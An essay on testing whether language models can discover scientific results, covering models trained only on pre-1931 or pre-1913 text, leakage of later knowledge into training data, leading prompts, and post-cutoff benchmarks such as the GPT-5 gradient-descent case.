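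Some researchers doubt that any language model could pass. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's theory fitted the measurements extremely well, and astronomers had attributed the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy expects a system that learns by reducing its errors to explain the shift in the same way, by adding a planet. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he doesn't accept that it could find those assumptions itself.

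His argument is about how models learn during training, so it leaves open whether a trained model could work through a thought experiment in words, such as Einstein's observer in free fall. The 1911 test is also a poor way to find out, because Einstein had already published one of the key assumptions by then. A 1906 cutoff would be better.

### talkie and its modern twin

The vintage models built so far are much too weak for such a test, but they show what the method involves. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026)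 still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, so any difference between the two should come from the text rather than model size. On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge tests, and talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy.

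In an early attempt to test how well talkie anticipates the future, they measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. The measure is the number of bits per byte of text:

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) / *n*

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the whole description and *n* is its length in bytes. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2<sup>−120</sup>, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

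Surprise is only a rough measure of foresight, because new vocabulary in descriptions of later events may raise it whether or not a model could have foreseen the events. The rise also suggests the date filter kept out most later knowledge, but an average over hundreds of descriptions can't rule out individual leaks.

Levine and colleagues also tested talkie on Python programming, which no text from before 1931 could have taught. They gave it a few example programs and asked it to write others, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. Vintage models did far worse than modern ones but improved steadily with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by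 changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts it could easily have succeeded by luck. A model that makes the right one-character change in only 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Comparing the decoder with a problem that needs an equally small but less natural change would help to distinguish understanding from trial and error.

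### How later knowledge gets in

Despite the date filter, talkie learned about some events after 1930. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Levine and colleagues name two ways this can happen. A library catalogue may give a modern document an early date, or an old book may include an introduction or footnotes added later. They trained a classifier to discard documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

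Scanning can add modern text too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier vintage model that still writes "Digitized by Google". They removed ownership stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from the scans for their own model, TypewriterLM. Newer scanning software uses a language model to read the page, and its errors are less obvious. Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

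Even a small leak can matter. One part in 100,000 of talkie's training text is 2.6 million tokens, or about 20 books of ordinary length. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy of a question and its answer sometimes improved a model's accuracy. A single introduction added later to a physics book could summarise relativity in a paragraph.

A model can also gain knowledge after pretraining, when developers teach it to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues started with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the researchers accept that Sonnet's preferences shaped the model. After this training, the smaller version of talkie wrote in modern-style lists.

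Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only responses whose words all appear in a single passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any response that broke the rule. The rule applies only to the wording of the responses, but Claude Opus wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples and a language model helped choose which responses to keep. Old words can also express a new idea. A physics book of 1900 could contain every word of "matter bends space", so the rule can't replace checking what the responses mean.

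To check the finished model, Luo and colleagues compiled 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Like talkie, the vintage models assigned lower probability to events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, varied little with the date of the event. They also ask each model to explain an event and give its year, because a correct answer about an event after the cutoff points to a specific leak. An evaluator running the 1911 test would need to ask similar questions about relativity, in many wordings, before asking the model to discover it.

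### Too little old text

People wrote far less before 1931 than the web now holds, and only part of what they wrote survives in digital form. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times as many as talkie was trained on and nearly 280 times the 54 billion that Luo and colleagues collected for TypewriterLM. Books make up more than 99% of TypewriterLM's training text and Royal Society papers only 0.13%, so it contains little of the science that a discovery might start from.

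Scanning errors greatly reduce how much a model can learn from the available text. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models with two modern ones on two sets of ARC's school science questions and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Guessing gives about 25% on all three tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

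| Model | Training text | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The modern wording and subjects of the questions put the vintage models at a disadvantage. But a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions can't be expected to produce general relativity, and its failure to do so isn't evidence about whether language models can be original. Training for conversation doesn't solve the problem. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the conversational version of talkie struggled even to fill gaps in a text,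 while recent reasoning models scored above 90% on such tasks.

A useful control would be a second vintage model of the same size, trained on text that includes the discovery, such as general relativity. If that model can't explain general relativity despite that training, the earlier model's failure to discover it is uninformative. Some suitable models already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

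More text would also help. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still far behind current models. An earlier cutoff, such as 1911, would leave less text to train on.

Adapting a modern model is much cheaper, but it doesn't remove what the model knows. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, and a program that estimates a text's date placed most of the results in the twenty-first century. Further training on period passages made GPT-4o mini's style much more convincing. But when experts were asked to pick the real passage from four, they chose it 56% of the time and the adapted model's text 30%. For a test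 of discovery, the style matters less than the model's original training data, which still includes a century of later physics.

### What the prompt gives away

Michael Hla tried something close to the 1911 test with GPT-1900, the smallest model in the table's vintage group. He gave it observations from the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. By his account, some of its statements resembled the later ideas, for instance that light consists of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. It did not derive either theory, and he considered it too small for sustained reasoning.

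Such statements are hard to interpret. Someone who knows the right answer can pick a promising sentence out of many poor ones, which a physicist in 1900 could not have done. The sentence about light may also come partly from older books, since Newton had already described light as a stream of particles. A fair test would include every answer the model gave, rated by judges who don't know which model wrote it.

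Choosing which observations to put in the prompt is a bigger problem, because that choice is part of the discovery. In 1911, physicists had many unexplained results, and nobody could tell them which ones would lead to a new theory of gravity. The examples below show how much a prompt can leave out or give away.

| What the prompt supplies | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|
| A request for a better theory of gravity | The relevant facts, the assumptions and the equations |
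| The unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit | Why a hidden planet is the wrong explanation, the assumptions and the equations |
| The same shift, and the fact that a falling person feels no weight | What the two facts have to do with each other, and the equations |
| An instruction to treat gravity as curved space and time | The equations |

The same objection applies to much older programs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a system from the 1970s and 1980s that rediscovered scientific laws by looking for constant ratios and products in tables of numbers. Suppose such a program receives each planet's distance from the Sun (*d*, relative to the Earth's) and the length of its year (*t*, in Earth years). For Jupiter, *d* is 5.20 and *t* is 11.86, so *d*³ and *t*² are both about 141. For the Earth, both are 1. The program can find Kepler's third law, *d*³ =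 *t*², by trying a few powers. But whoever prepared the table had already left out irrelevant data, such as the planets' sizes, colours and moons.

An evaluator could reveal less about the answer by supplying a long list of puzzles that scientists of the time were discussing, including some that turned out to be measurement errors. Historians who don't know which theory the test is about could compile the list from journals of the period. The evaluator should also settle on the prompt before seeing any answers, since trying prompts until one works uses the evaluator's knowledge of the solution to guide the model.

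### Results newer than the model

A cheaper approach is to test a current model on a result published after its knowledge cutoff. The model is as capable as any available, and the evaluator doesn't have to train anything. The best-known example is a test that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, ran on GPT-5 Pro in August 2025.

The problem concerned gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function *f* by repeatedly stepping downhill:

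*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*n*</sub> − *η*∇*f*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here ∇*f* is the gradient, or slope, and *η* sets the step size. In an early 2025 paper, Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir asked when each step lowers *f* by no more than the step before. Values of 100, 60, 40 and 30 meet this condition, with drops of 40, 20 and 10, but 100, 90 and 60 do not. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most *L*, they proved that the condition always holds if *η* is at most 1/*L* and can fail if *η* is above 1.75/*L*, which left the range in between open.

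Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version of the paper and asked it to improve the result. The model proved that the condition holds up to 1.5/*L*. The paper's second version, which was already public, had closed the gap by proving it up to 1.75/*L*.

A short argument shows where the 1.5 can come from. Let *g*<sub>0</sub> and *g*<sub>1</sub> be the gradients at two successive points. Standard properties of these functions imply that one drop exceeds the next by at least

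(1/*L* − *η*) ‖*g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>‖²

which can't be negative if *η* is at most 1/*L*. A sharper inequality, also found in textbooks, adds 1/(2*L*) inside the brackets:

(3/(2*L*) − *η*) ‖*g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>‖²

The condition therefore holds up to 1.5/*L*. This improvement was not in the first version of the paper, but it needed only familiar tools.

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gives GPT-5's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, several months before either version appeared. The model could in principle have found the second version online, but Bubeck pointed out that it would then have had the better bound, and that its proof was closer to the first version's. However, people had posed the question, written the original proof and identified the gap, and asking for an improvement hinted that one was possible. Bubeck also chose to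 publish this single success, so we can't infer from it how often such attempts fail.

Benchmarks can test many results this way. *FIRE-Bench* asks AI agents to rediscover findings from published papers by running their own experiments, and compares their performance on papers from before and after each model's cutoff. At similar difficulty, GPT-5 and o4-mini had no consistent advantage on the older papers. *FIRE-Bench* calls the comparison coarse because the groups were small and the cutoffs are approximate. The agents also had to obtain each result from working code, which makes a memorised conclusion less useful.

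A late publication date offers no protection if the evaluator supplies later information with the question. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) asked models which drug targets would advance to clinical trials and gave them evidence from a database of biomedical relations. Using today's database instead of one from the time of the decision improved every model's predictions. For most of the successful targets, the evidence included the trial the model was supposed to predict. Paleka and colleagues pointed out that date-limited web searches leak in the same way. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that such leaks were common across more than 73,000 pages and recommended using stored copies of the web instead.

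### Leaving out a topic instead of a period

Developers can also filter a modern training set by topic. This keeps nearly all of the text, including recent text, so the model should be much stronger than a vintage model. The main evidence comes from safety research. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. They searched for documents containing suspicious terms and had a classifier decide which of those to remove.

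The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models that had received safety treatment only after pretraining. This supports the view that leaving material out of training is more durable than removing it later, and fits the results of Lee and colleagues, whose unlearned models quickly relearned the missing material unless distillation followed the unlearning.

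The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. This is a weakness for safety but useful for a test of discovery, which needs a model that lacks the answer and can still reason about the subject.

Filtering out a famous discovery would be harder than filtering out specialised biology. General relativity appears in modern text about satellite navigation, black holes, the age of the universe and science-fiction films. A filter for the word "relativity" would miss many of these texts, and a broader filter would also remove much of the mathematics and astronomy needed to derive the theory. The evaluator must again define the boundary of the forget-closure, this time across trillions of tokens, and train a new model whenever that boundary changes. A little-known theorem with few applications would be a more practical target.

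### Rediscovery and prospective discovery

In all these tests, the model has to rediscover a known result, so the evaluator can score the answer at once and repeat the test with other models. Renamed scientific episodes, anonymised bibliographies and re-derivation after unlearning have the same advantage. In prospective discovery, the model proposes something nobody has established, and a proof or a new experiment then shows whether it is right.

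King's own robot, Adam, is an early example. It formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its conclusions. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Nobody could have stored the results of those experiments beforehand.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) has AI systems form and test scientific claims from existing data. Its developers can show that the original conclusions never entered the system's workspace, but not that the underlying model had never read the papers. They also say that a high score does not count as a first discovery in the real world, which would need new data and confirmation by independent teams.

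They plan an intermediate design in which the system has to record its claim, and what evidence would confirm it, before they release the data that can test it. If those data are new and unpublished, the model can't have memorised them, and the evaluator doesn't need to wait years for an answer.

In prospective discovery, the evaluator can't know in advance whether a problem is solvable, so a failure is hard to interpret, and a success may take years to confirm. It can also be hard to tell how much of a result is new. In 1986, Don Swanson linked fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, by combining two sets of papers that didn't refer to each other. A language model that made such a connection would be using memorised facts, but it wouldn't have read the conclusion anywhere.
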